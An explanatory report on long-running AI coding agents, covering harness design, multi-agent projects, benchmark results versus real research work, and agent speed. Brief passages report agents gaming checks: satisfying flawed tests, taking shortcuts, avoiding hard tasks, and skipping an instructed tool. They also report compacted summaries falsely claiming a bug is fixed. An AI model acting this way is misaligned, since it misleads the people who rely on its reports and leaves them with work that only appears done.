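An agent can also write a plan and keep a progress file. Files stay on disk when the harness clears the context window, so the agent can reread them. For the shop's report program, the file might record that the loader now reads both date formats, that the August test passes and that nobody has checked the September total. It should also record failed attempts, because otherwise the agent may repeat them.

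LongHorizon-Harness, the system with a manager, an executor and an auditor, keeps such a record. It marks each requirement as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted and notes the evidence. Ma and colleagues describe a task in which a dialog box in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, stopped responding. In Claude Code, the model detected this but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps. In LongHorizon-Harness, the separate record showed later executors that this route had failed, and they looked for the missing evidence, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92.

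Compaction keeps a run going after the context window fills up, usually by having the model summarise the older material. The summary may leave out the exact wording of an error or the reason for rejecting an approach. It may also contain a false claim, such as "the login bug is fixed", when the output that would disprove it is no longer in the context. Agents can limit the damage by keeping the original logs and results in files.

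Sinha and colleagues tried the cruder method of showing the model only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept its running total correct. But that task requires remembering only the last total, whereas a programmer may need to remember a decision from the first hour of a project until its last day.

A harness can also give each subtask to an agent with a fresh context window. The new agent starts without the old errors or thousands of lines of irrelevant output, but it needs a complete brief and may use tokens rereading files that the previous agent had already worked through. If the brief omits a requirement, the new agent may complete its subtask as described and still break the project.

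An agent tends to accept its own account of its work as correct, so it helps to have a separate agent check the work. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to standardise a document's headings using the styles in LibreOffice, an office program. The agent running in Claude Code edited the file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. LongHorizon-Harness's executor used LibreOffice as instructed, its auditor then confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the underlying file, and the run scored 0.89. A checker helps less when it shares the agent's misunderstanding, as happened when StateAct's final check approved most of the imperfect results it reviewed.

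The last remedy is to run several agents in parallel, which shortens the run but makes coordination harder. Each agent usually works on its own copy of the code and then merges its changes into the shared version. Two agents may edit the same lines, and even changes to different files can pass their tests separately but fail when combined, so the tests have to run again after each merge.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin of the code-editor company Cursor, describes several failed attempts to coordinate agents. At first, agents with equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock stopped two of them from changing it at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Removing the lock helped, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

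Cursor eventually gave its agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

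### How much can a harness add?

LongHorizon-Harness combines most of these remedies, apart from parallel work. Its gain of 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is equivalent to about seven of the 89 tasks. Ma and colleagues averaged three runs per task, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single run. The gains on other benchmarks were larger, although the costs varied a lot:

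| Benchmark and model | Without it (%) | With it (%) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7 | 77.2 | 24% fewer |
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8 | 80.7 | 2.3 times as many |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 8.3 | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6 | 35.3 | none given |

WeaveBench has 114 tasks that combine screen and command-line work. WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench give the fairest comparisons, because Claude Code did the tasks both with and without the extra layer. The OSWorld 2.0 baselines used a different set-up that allowed one action at a time, and the gain for Opus 4.7 is only five tasks.

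The auditor used 38% of the tokens on Terminal-Bench and the manager 8%, but the total fell, so the executors must have wasted far fewer. Weak models benefit less in token use. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the harness cut Claude Opus 4.7's use from 16.5 million tokens per task to 11.1 million, but raised Qwen's from 10.7 million to 34.3 million. Ma and colleagues think the weaker model needed more rounds of checking and repair. Qwen's average score also rose, from 0.52 to 0.73, slightly above the 0.68 that Opus got in Claude Code alone.

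A harness can't supply an ability the model lacks. Scores on some categories of short analytical tasks in Terminal-Bench improved little or fell, presumably because the hard part was a single piece of reasoning, so better records didn't help.

### Runs of days and weeks

Many programmers changed their view of agents during the winter of 2025–26. A prominent example is Andrej Karpathy, who used to develop AI at Tesla and OpenAI. In October 2025 he called the hype about agents exaggerated, but a few months later he thought they had become reliable, The Decoder reported in *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He credited better models that could stay on a task for longer. An agent had built him a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, which he said would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier. He still thinks agents need human direction,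 judgement and taste.

That is one programmer's impression, and 30 minutes isn't a long run. Three projects from 2026 ran agents for much longer. Cursor had agents build a web browser, Anthropic had them build a C compiler, and Epoch AI and METR created MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate an existing program. The MirrorCode column below describes a single run by Claude Opus 4.7.

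| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler | A MirrorCode run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | close to a week | nearly 2,000 sessions | 14 hours |
| Agents | hundreds | 16 | one |
| Cost | none given | just under $20,000 | $251 |
| Human help | design of the harness and prompts | design of the harness and tests | none during the run |
| Tests available beforehand | none mentioned | extensive | examples of correct behaviour |
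| Known defects | none listed | no 16-bit x86 compiler, among others | none reported |

#### Cursor's browser

Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of code for the browser, in about 1,000 files. This shows that hundreds of agents can add to one project for days without bringing it to a halt, which had been in doubt after the trouble with locks. The amount of code is weak evidence of the browser's quality, because Lin doesn't report how many web pages it displays correctly, and much of the code could be duplicated or useless.

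The company's other experiments are easier to assess. One agent made video rendering in a Cursor product 25 times faster, and the company merged that code. In another project, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's interface from one programming framework to another, adding about 266,000 lines of code and removing about 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

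Lin found that GPT-5.2 followed instructions and stayed focused over long runs better than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. People also spent a lot of time on the prompts, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. Cursor sells coding agents, so it has an interest in a favourable account, but Lin admits that some agents ran far too long and that the system still needed regular fresh starts.

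#### Anthropic's C compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Writing one is a good task for agents because anyone can check the result by compiling an existing program and seeing whether it runs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote one in about 100,000 lines of Rust, another programming language. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families. The cost averaged about $10 per session and about 20 cents per line of code.

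Nobody actively steered the agents during the work, but Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had prepared it carefully. A summary by sahilds1 (2026) mentions the tests, working environment and feedback he had to build for the agents. Other notes, also called *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, stress that the method works only if the automatic checks are nearly perfect. If a check is wrong, unsupervised agents will spend their time satisfying it.

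The compiler also handles large programs such as the databases SQLite and Postgres, but Carlini couldn't remove all of its limitations. For example, it lacks a compiler for 16-bit x86 code, which PC processors still use early in startup. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools. Lattner was generally impressed and compared the result to "a competent textbook implementation". That seems fair, because compilers are among the best-documented kinds of software and the agents, though they had no internet access, had presumably learned a great deal about them in training.

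#### MirrorCode

MirrorCode tests long programming projects under more controlled conditions. According to a description that Backlist (2026) reposted, the agent can run the original program and gets its documentation and some tests, but it has to write a new version from scratch without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* says the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent hasn't seen. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters and tools for biology.

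Rein (2026) announced the first results in April in *MirrorCode: Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks*, reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 had recreated a program of about 16,000 lines. A summary, *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, gives the budget for a run as a billion tokens, or about $550. No context window is nearly that large, so the harness used compaction. The researchers excluded programs that the models could reproduce from memory.

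Opus 4.7's 14-hour run is the most striking result since then. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that METR and Epoch AI estimate a person would need two to 17 weeks for the same task. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the model, but he did not make the estimate. The estimate is rough, with an upper end more than eight times its lower end.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 got the top score, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI and METR think the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could have recreated only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The 19-day run cost $2,600. It lasted more than 30 times as long as the 14-hour run, but that may be because its task was harder or just because the agent was slower.

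MirrorCode removes one of the main difficulties of software development, which is deciding what the program should do. An agent that is unsure can run the original program to see the right output, so it can correct misunderstandings quickly. Few new projects come with such a complete reference. METR needs longer tasks for its time-horizon suite, and MirrorCode was one attempt to supply them. But one of the benchmark's makers, replying to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, wrote that MirrorCode's tasks had turned out to be less representative of the ones already in the suite.

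## Success on real work compared with benchmark tasks

The description of a benchmark task usually contains most of what the agent needs to know, and a program can score the result. Office work is rarely so self-contained or easy to score. Lee points out that one task often depends on other tasks or other people, goals can change during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. An agent's success on benchmark tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its success on the tasks people give it at work.

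Suppose the owner of the shop with the monthly report asks an agent to "include returns". The bookkeeper knows that a return counts against the month of the original order, but this isn't written in the files, so a new employee or an agent would have to ask or guess. The instruction is also unclear, because the owner may want returns subtracted from the total or listed separately, and she may not have decided.

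The agent might then write code that passes every test but copies the date handling from load.py into a second file. The next time somebody changes the date format, one of the copies will stop working. Tests rarely measure this kind of quality, but a programmer reviewing the change would probably object.

The owner also chooses which tasks to delegate. If she gives the agent only jobs she expects it to do well, it will have a high success rate, but that is little evidence of how it would do on the jobs she keeps. If she delegates harder jobs as the agent improves, its success rate may stay flat while its abilities grow.

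### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

Quality is the easiest of these differences to study separately, because people can review the same code that the tests scored. METR did this in August 2025 with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged none of the code they examined ready to merge. Common problems included too few new tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain.

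An agent could fail every task by this standard and still save its user some work. METR estimated that fixing an attempt that had passed the tests would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. The study tested only one model on 18 tasks, which is too little to measure the gap precisely, but METR still cites it as evidence that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

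METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, was a larger study. Four maintainers (programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers' judgments vary, and these four approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged. Even after METR adjusted for this, about half of the agents' test-passing patches were not good enough to merge. The adjusted merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

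The agents had only one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human programmer normally revises a pull request after a review. The study therefore shows how often an agent's first draft is acceptable, and some of the rejected patches may have needed only a small change. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models may write better code as well as pass more tests. It would therefore be a mistake to halve Claude Fable 5's 95% score on SWE-bench Verified to estimate how many of its patches maintainers would accept.

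### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

AI companies' own records are more relevant to the original question because they cover work that employees chose to delegate. OpenAI released its first detailed figures in September 2026 and updated them in November.

For the September figures, OpenAI used an agent to judge whether the coding agent had succeeded at researchers' tasks and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Nobody timed a person doing the same work. OpenAI excluded uncertain cases and tasks for which it could not find a true outcome, and plotted a result only if it drew on at least 50 sessions and 50 users.

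These rules make the results more reliable but less representative. For example, a request to find out why a training run is unstable may never get a clear answer, so it would not count as a success or a failure. OpenAI's figures therefore cover messier work than a benchmark does, but probably cleaner work than its researchers do as a whole. The classifier can also make mistakes, as the judges in AgentHorizon did when they approved runs that looked competent but did the wrong task.

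According to OpenAI's November estimates, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the November rates may not be comparable with those in the September charts.

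In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the November figures, because a system can complete some well-defined tasks that would take a researcher several days and still need help with most tasks that would take an afternoon.

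Success depends heavily on the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post with two that appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
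| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to watch for signs of trouble, many of which appear in a log. Writing code to run finished models probably requires much more prior context, because the code has to fit into a large private system and work efficiently on particular hardware. However, OpenAI's figures can't be used to separate the effect of needing that context from the effect of ordinary technical difficulty.

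The remaining 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so a summary published with Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) misreads the 25% when it gives a failure rate of 75%. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If the same were true of code for running models, agents would complete more than half of those tasks, counting those where a person helped. An intervention also doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have failed, because the researcher may have changed the request or lost patience.

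### Better agents or easier tasks?

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise from 23% to 46%. The rise therefore doesn't show that agents became twice as good.

Suppose researchers give an agent only two types of task, and its success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for tasks that involve code for running models. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of its tasks, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agent hasn't improved. Sorting tasks by length wouldn't remove this effect, because a three-hour task can be of either type.

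Something like this probably explains part of the rise. According to OpenAI's September breakdown of agents' output, monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August, and these types of work have the highest success rates in the table. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which should have lowered the success rate. One way to separate the effects would be to give the March and October models the same sample of requests.

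Changes in how OpenAI researchers seek help provide evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over those questions. These declines fit the high success rate for technical questions and suggest that researchers trust the agents' answers enough to ask colleagues less often.

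Researchers rarely let agents decide what to study. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of agents' output in the September data. The success rates therefore provide little evidence about the kind of judgement that METR tested when it asked models to design evaluations.

### Heavier use of agents

OpenAI's researchers now use agents far more than they did in the summer. The median researcher's daily use, valued at API list prices (what an outside developer would pay), rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use reached $23,000 in October, about twice the September figure.

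These amounts don't measure useful work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI explained that the rise can reflect more activity, a switch to more expensive models, and changes in how models and harnesses behave. If a new model uses twice as many tokens to finish the same task at the same price per token, the value of its use doubles even though the researcher gets no more work done.

Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The August figure of 3.1 isn't directly comparable because it was measured per workday of human labour. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per human workday. By mid-October, more than two thirds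 of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and more than a tenth had at least 16.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These were hypothetical choices by employees of a company that sells agents, so the percentages deserve some scepticism.

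People who use agents all day evidently find them valuable despite the failure rates. In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop", meaning low-quality output that needs careful checking, and about agents' poor research taste. An agent that fails half of its tasks can still be worth having if its failures are easy to spot and its successes save hours. A benchmark's success rate doesn't reflect the effort of checking or the value of a partly finished job.

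### Naam's case against the graphs

Google DeepMind published a chart like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam combines the two companies' data to argue that the best-known forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do in real work.

Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Converting the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's 80% horizon gives roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected experts to be only up to ten times as fast as the newcomers who set its human times. Naam concludes that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard, and he argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

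#### How solid are the 16 minutes?

Naam's 16 minutes is longer than OpenAI's raw results would give. He adjusted the time upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. This makes his argument fairer, but the figure then depends on a guess about how often these problems occur.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, but its fitted success rate was 89% for tasks of about eight minutes. Making one task in ten impossible could therefore cut its 80% horizon by more than two-thirds without any change in its abilities.

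As a rough check, METR's formula can be applied to the two success rates that OpenAI gives for October. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two bands, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because this calculation doesn't account for impossible tasks. If the success rate for the longer band were 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the horizon would be 24 or 10 minutes, respectively. OpenAI also has results for other task lengths, and a fit that included short tasks would be more reliable. But the estimate would have to be off by much more than this for the horizon to be several hours.

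#### How much of the gap comes from extrapolation?

Naam compares the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from the index, which may be wrong for the newest models.

However, extrapolation explains only a small part of the gap. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart. That is 15 times as long as his figure for OpenAI, even though the model is months older than those in use at OpenAI in October. The comparison mixes models from two companies, but it suggests that the gap would remain large with a measured horizon rather than an extrapolated one.

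#### Newcomers and experts

METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, so it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's usual work. That employee might need only one hour for a task that takes a newcomer eight. Some difference between METR's scale and office time is therefore expected, and the scenario *AI 2027* also allowed for one. Naam acknowledges this but thinks 33 and 41 are too far above ten.

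A model with an 80% horizon of nine hours and a curve as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's should complete about 83% of six-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. But if OpenAI's researchers are ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, a task that takes them six hours would take a newcomer 60, and the same model should complete about 57% of tasks that long.

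On these assumptions, prior context explains more than half of the difference between 83% and 35%. The remaining 20 points or so could come from unclear instructions, broken tools, stricter standards or a wrong conversion from index points. But a factor of ten is the top of METR's expected range, and a smaller factor would leave more of the difference unexplained. OpenAI's September post also refers only to the time "a human" would take, without specifying how well that person knows the project. If the classifier estimated the time for a newcomer, prior context couldn't explain the gap in this way.

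#### Is the gap growing?

Naam accepts that exponential growth can close a large gap quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months per doubling. His case against the forecasts therefore depends on his claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

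The same rough calculation can be applied to OpenAI's March and October rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimated 80% horizon barely changed, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, close to the rate on METR's own tasks. The two horizons grew at different rates because success in October fell less steeply as tasks got longer. Agents became much better at long tasks, but something seems to have kept them from becoming reliable on short ones. Impossible requests and faulty tools could be the reason, because they affect tasks of every length.

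Both growth rates are imprecise because each is estimated from only two success rates, and the researchers' choice of tasks changed over the same months. The true growth was faster than the table suggests if they kept giving agents harder work as the models improved, and slower if they learned to avoid the agents' weak points. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that agents are becoming dependable as fast as METR's trend implies, but it doesn't show that agents' progress on real work has been slow in general.

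#### Which real work?

Naam chose AI research because many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will soon automate it. His data are well suited to testing that assumption but less informative about ordinary programming or bookkeeping, which may be easier for an agent or may depend even more on unwritten knowledge.

Anthropic hasn't released data comparable with OpenAI's 46%. It says the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. An agent could therefore lead a task that OpenAI would count as needing help. Anthropic's figure also gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

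METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) is also hard to use here. It covers clearly defined tasks, so the gains might not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, and they prevent outsiders from checking whether Anthropic's agents show the same gap.

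### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid work from outside AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, so an agent can't succeed by passing a flawed test.

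At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. METR's curves for the leading models of that time imply success on roughly 30% of software tasks of the same length. The difference is probably due partly to stricter judges and partly to the kind of work, since many of the projects required drawings, video or 3D models, while METR's tasks mostly involve code. The launch result is more than a year old and predates the large gains on screen-based tasks in 2026, so it is a baseline for measuring progress but a poor estimate of what agents can do now.

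## How fast agents write code and operate software

Claims about agents' speed can refer to different things. Token speed is the number of tokens a model produces per second. Task time is the clock time an agent needs to finish a job, which can be compared with a person's time for the same job. Throughput is the combined output of all the agents someone runs at once. A model can write a hundred times faster than a person types, yet the agent using it may finish a job only a few times faster than the person, or even more slowly.

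### Token speed and typing

An English word averages roughly 1.3 tokens, so a person who types 40 words a minute produces about 53 tokens a minute, or about one a second. A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about a hundred times as fast.

The leading models come close to that speed. These figures come from a version of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* that doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. The score and the cost per task are for the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

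| Model and reasoning effort | Tokens per second | Wait before the answer | Total time | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 97 | 644 s | 649 s | 58 | $10.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 80 | 31 s | 37 s | 52 | $3.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 80 | 5 s | 11 s | 35 | $0.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 79 | 237 s | 244 s | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 58 | 2 s | 11 s | 43 | $1.42 |
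| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 83 | 104 s | 110 s | 59 | $7.76 |

Judging by these times, the answer is about 500 tokens long. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 writes the answer in five seconds, but the whole reply takes almost 11 minutes. This works out to 0.8 answer tokens per second, slightly slower than the typist. The model presumably spends almost all of the wait reasoning, since the wait drops to five seconds at low effort. A person would also need time to think, so the typing comparison leaves out most of the work on both sides.

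Some models are much faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports a speed of more than 1,000 tokens a second for Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs on Cerebras's specialized chips. The full-size GPT-5.3-Codex runs at 81 tokens a second on the leaderboard. At launch, Codex-Spark could process only text, so it could not read screenshots. It also makes small edits and runs no tests unless the user asks, which saves time but leaves it without the feedback that helps agents correct their mistakes.

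According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has an optional fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

### From tokens to finished code

OpenAI estimates how long Codex-Spark takes to finish a task by adding up four parts:

task time = (output tokens ÷ output speed) + (input tokens ÷ input speed) + tool time + network time.

Models process input much faster than they write output, but an agent may read far more than it writes. Tool time includes builds and tests, which a faster model does not shorten.

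Suppose a programmer takes an hour to fix a bug with a 600-token change, spending ten minutes typing, six minutes on three test runs, and 44 minutes reading and thinking. A model that produces 100 tokens a second could write the same change in six seconds, a hundred times as fast as the programmer types it. But the agent also has to reason, write commands and try out code that it later discards, so it might produce 12,000 tokens in total, which takes 120 seconds. Processing input takes another 15 seconds, the network adds five, and the tests still take six minutes. The whole job therefore takes the agent 500 seconds, making it about seven times as fast as the programmer.

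At 1,000 tokens a second, the job would still take 392 seconds, because most of the time is spent running tests. Fable 5.2's fast mode would save at most 72 of the original 500 seconds, at double the price. If each test run took only five seconds, a tenfold increase in token speed would cut the job from 155 seconds to 47. Fast models are therefore most useful for small edits that can be checked quickly, and OpenAI presents Codex-Spark as a model for this kind of work.

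The time an agent spends writing depends as much on how many tokens it generates as on how fast it generates them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 on a set of coding benchmarks while using a fifth of the tokens. If both models wrote at the same speed, Opus 5 would spend five times as long generating text.

Agents also lose time between calls to the model. An agent that takes 100 steps calls the model at least 100 times, so half a second of overhead per call adds at least 50 seconds. While developing Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that a faster model wasn't enough, and it cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's machine and OpenAI's servers by 80%.

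### How much sooner agents finish

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Another reason is that many agents write code much faster than people do. METR doesn't publish an exact ratio because agents' times vary greatly with the harness and the company that runs the model.

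This comparison covers only successes. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and an agent needs 30 minutes and succeeds half of the time. On its successes, the agent is four times as fast. But somebody has to check each result, and has to do the task after all if the agent fails. If a is the agent's time, c the time for checking, h the person's time and p the success rate, the average time to get a correct result is

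a + c + (1 − p)h.

If an agent spends 30 minutes on a task that takes a person two hours, checking takes 15 minutes, and the person has to do the task after all half the time, the average is 30 + 15 + 60 = 105 minutes. That is only slightly less than the two hours the person would have taken alone. Even if the agent and the check took no time, the average would be 60 minutes, so an agent with a 50% success rate can at most halve the time needed. With a 90% success rate, the limit is a tenfold reduction.

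The formula somewhat underrates agents, because a failed attempt may still contain useful work and the person can do something else while the agent runs. METR's human times leave out people's failed attempts, which makes people look faster than they are, but the times also come from newcomers, who take longer than people familiar with the work.

Public timings of an agent and a person on the same coding task are rare. The MirrorCode benchmark comes fairly close. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated a program in 14 hours that would take a person an estimated two to 17 weeks. If the person worked 40 hours a week, the agent would be about six to 49 times as fast. However, nobody timed a person, and this was one of the benchmark's most striking successes.

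### Waiting for the next click

Agents have often been far slower than people in graphical interfaces. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They expected a person with basic skills to finish in under 30 seconds, so by their estimate the agent took more than 24 times as long.

The two agents spent very little of their time operating the computer. One of them, Agent S2, spent about 3% of its time taking screenshots and carrying out actions, 53% planning the next action, and 34% judging whether the last one had worked. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt contained the whole history. Using the accessibility tree often slowed the agents further, since building it took between three and 26 seconds.

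Agents also took unnecessary steps. GTA1, the other agent, had to make Bing the default search engine in one task. It planned the right click, but the model that chose the coordinates kept pointing to the tab bar instead of the settings. One such loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Abhyankar and colleagues report that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, but they derived those figures from a score that also penalises failed tasks. *UI-CUBE* (2025), which counts steps directly, finds that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. These ratios are too small to explain a 24-fold difference in time, so most of it must come from each step being slow.

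In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 113 tasks in programs such as the image editor GIMP. People who had practised the tasks took between 11 and 48 seconds on average, depending on the type of task and the program. Existing agents took between 83 seconds and 21 minutes, and succeeded at most 10% of the time. These averages include failed runs, and many agents kept trying until they had used all 30 permitted steps, so the times partly measure how long agents run before failing.

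Liu and colleagues then let an agent explore each program beforehand and record what it could and couldn't do. The average time fell to between 27 and 44 seconds, close to the human times, and success rose to between 25% and 37%. The agent saved most of this time by stopping early on tasks it had failed to master while exploring. Planning the whole task at once, instead of replanning after every click, saved only about ten seconds.

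The agents in both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Data from *OSWorld 2.0*, whose tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours, allow a rough estimate for a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 produced an average of 224,000 tokens per task at its highest reasoning effort, which would take 47 minutes at 80 tokens a second. The harness also paused for three seconds after every action, presumably to let the screen settle, which would add 24 minutes over 482 actions. The total of 71 minutes leaves out the time for processing input and running the programs, so the agent probably took about as long as a person.

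GPT-5.5 used only 37,000 tokens and 150 actions per task, which would take about 15 minutes on the same assumptions. It completed 13.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for Opus 4.8. So agents no longer seem to be 24 times slower on long desktop tasks, where they can also write code, but the fastest agents fail even more often than slower ones.

An agent can save time by sending several actions after a single look at the screen. For example, it can click on a field, type a name and press Enter without taking a new screenshot in between. Abhyankar and colleagues found that the spreadsheet tasks in OSWorld need about 13 actions but only four or five looks at the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 grouped its 482 actions into 103 calls to the model. But if a dialog box appears after the first action in a group, the rest may go to the wrong place.

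### Many agents at once

A person can run ten or a thousand agents at once, but how much time this saves depends on whether the work can be divided. A thousand agents could solve METR's thousand maths problems in about the time one agent needs to solve one. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

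Most projects are a mixture. If a share s of the work has to happen in order and n agents divide up the rest perfectly, the work gets done

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast. When a fifth of the work is sequential, ten agents finish 3.6 times as fast as one, a hundred agents finish 4.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than five times as fast.

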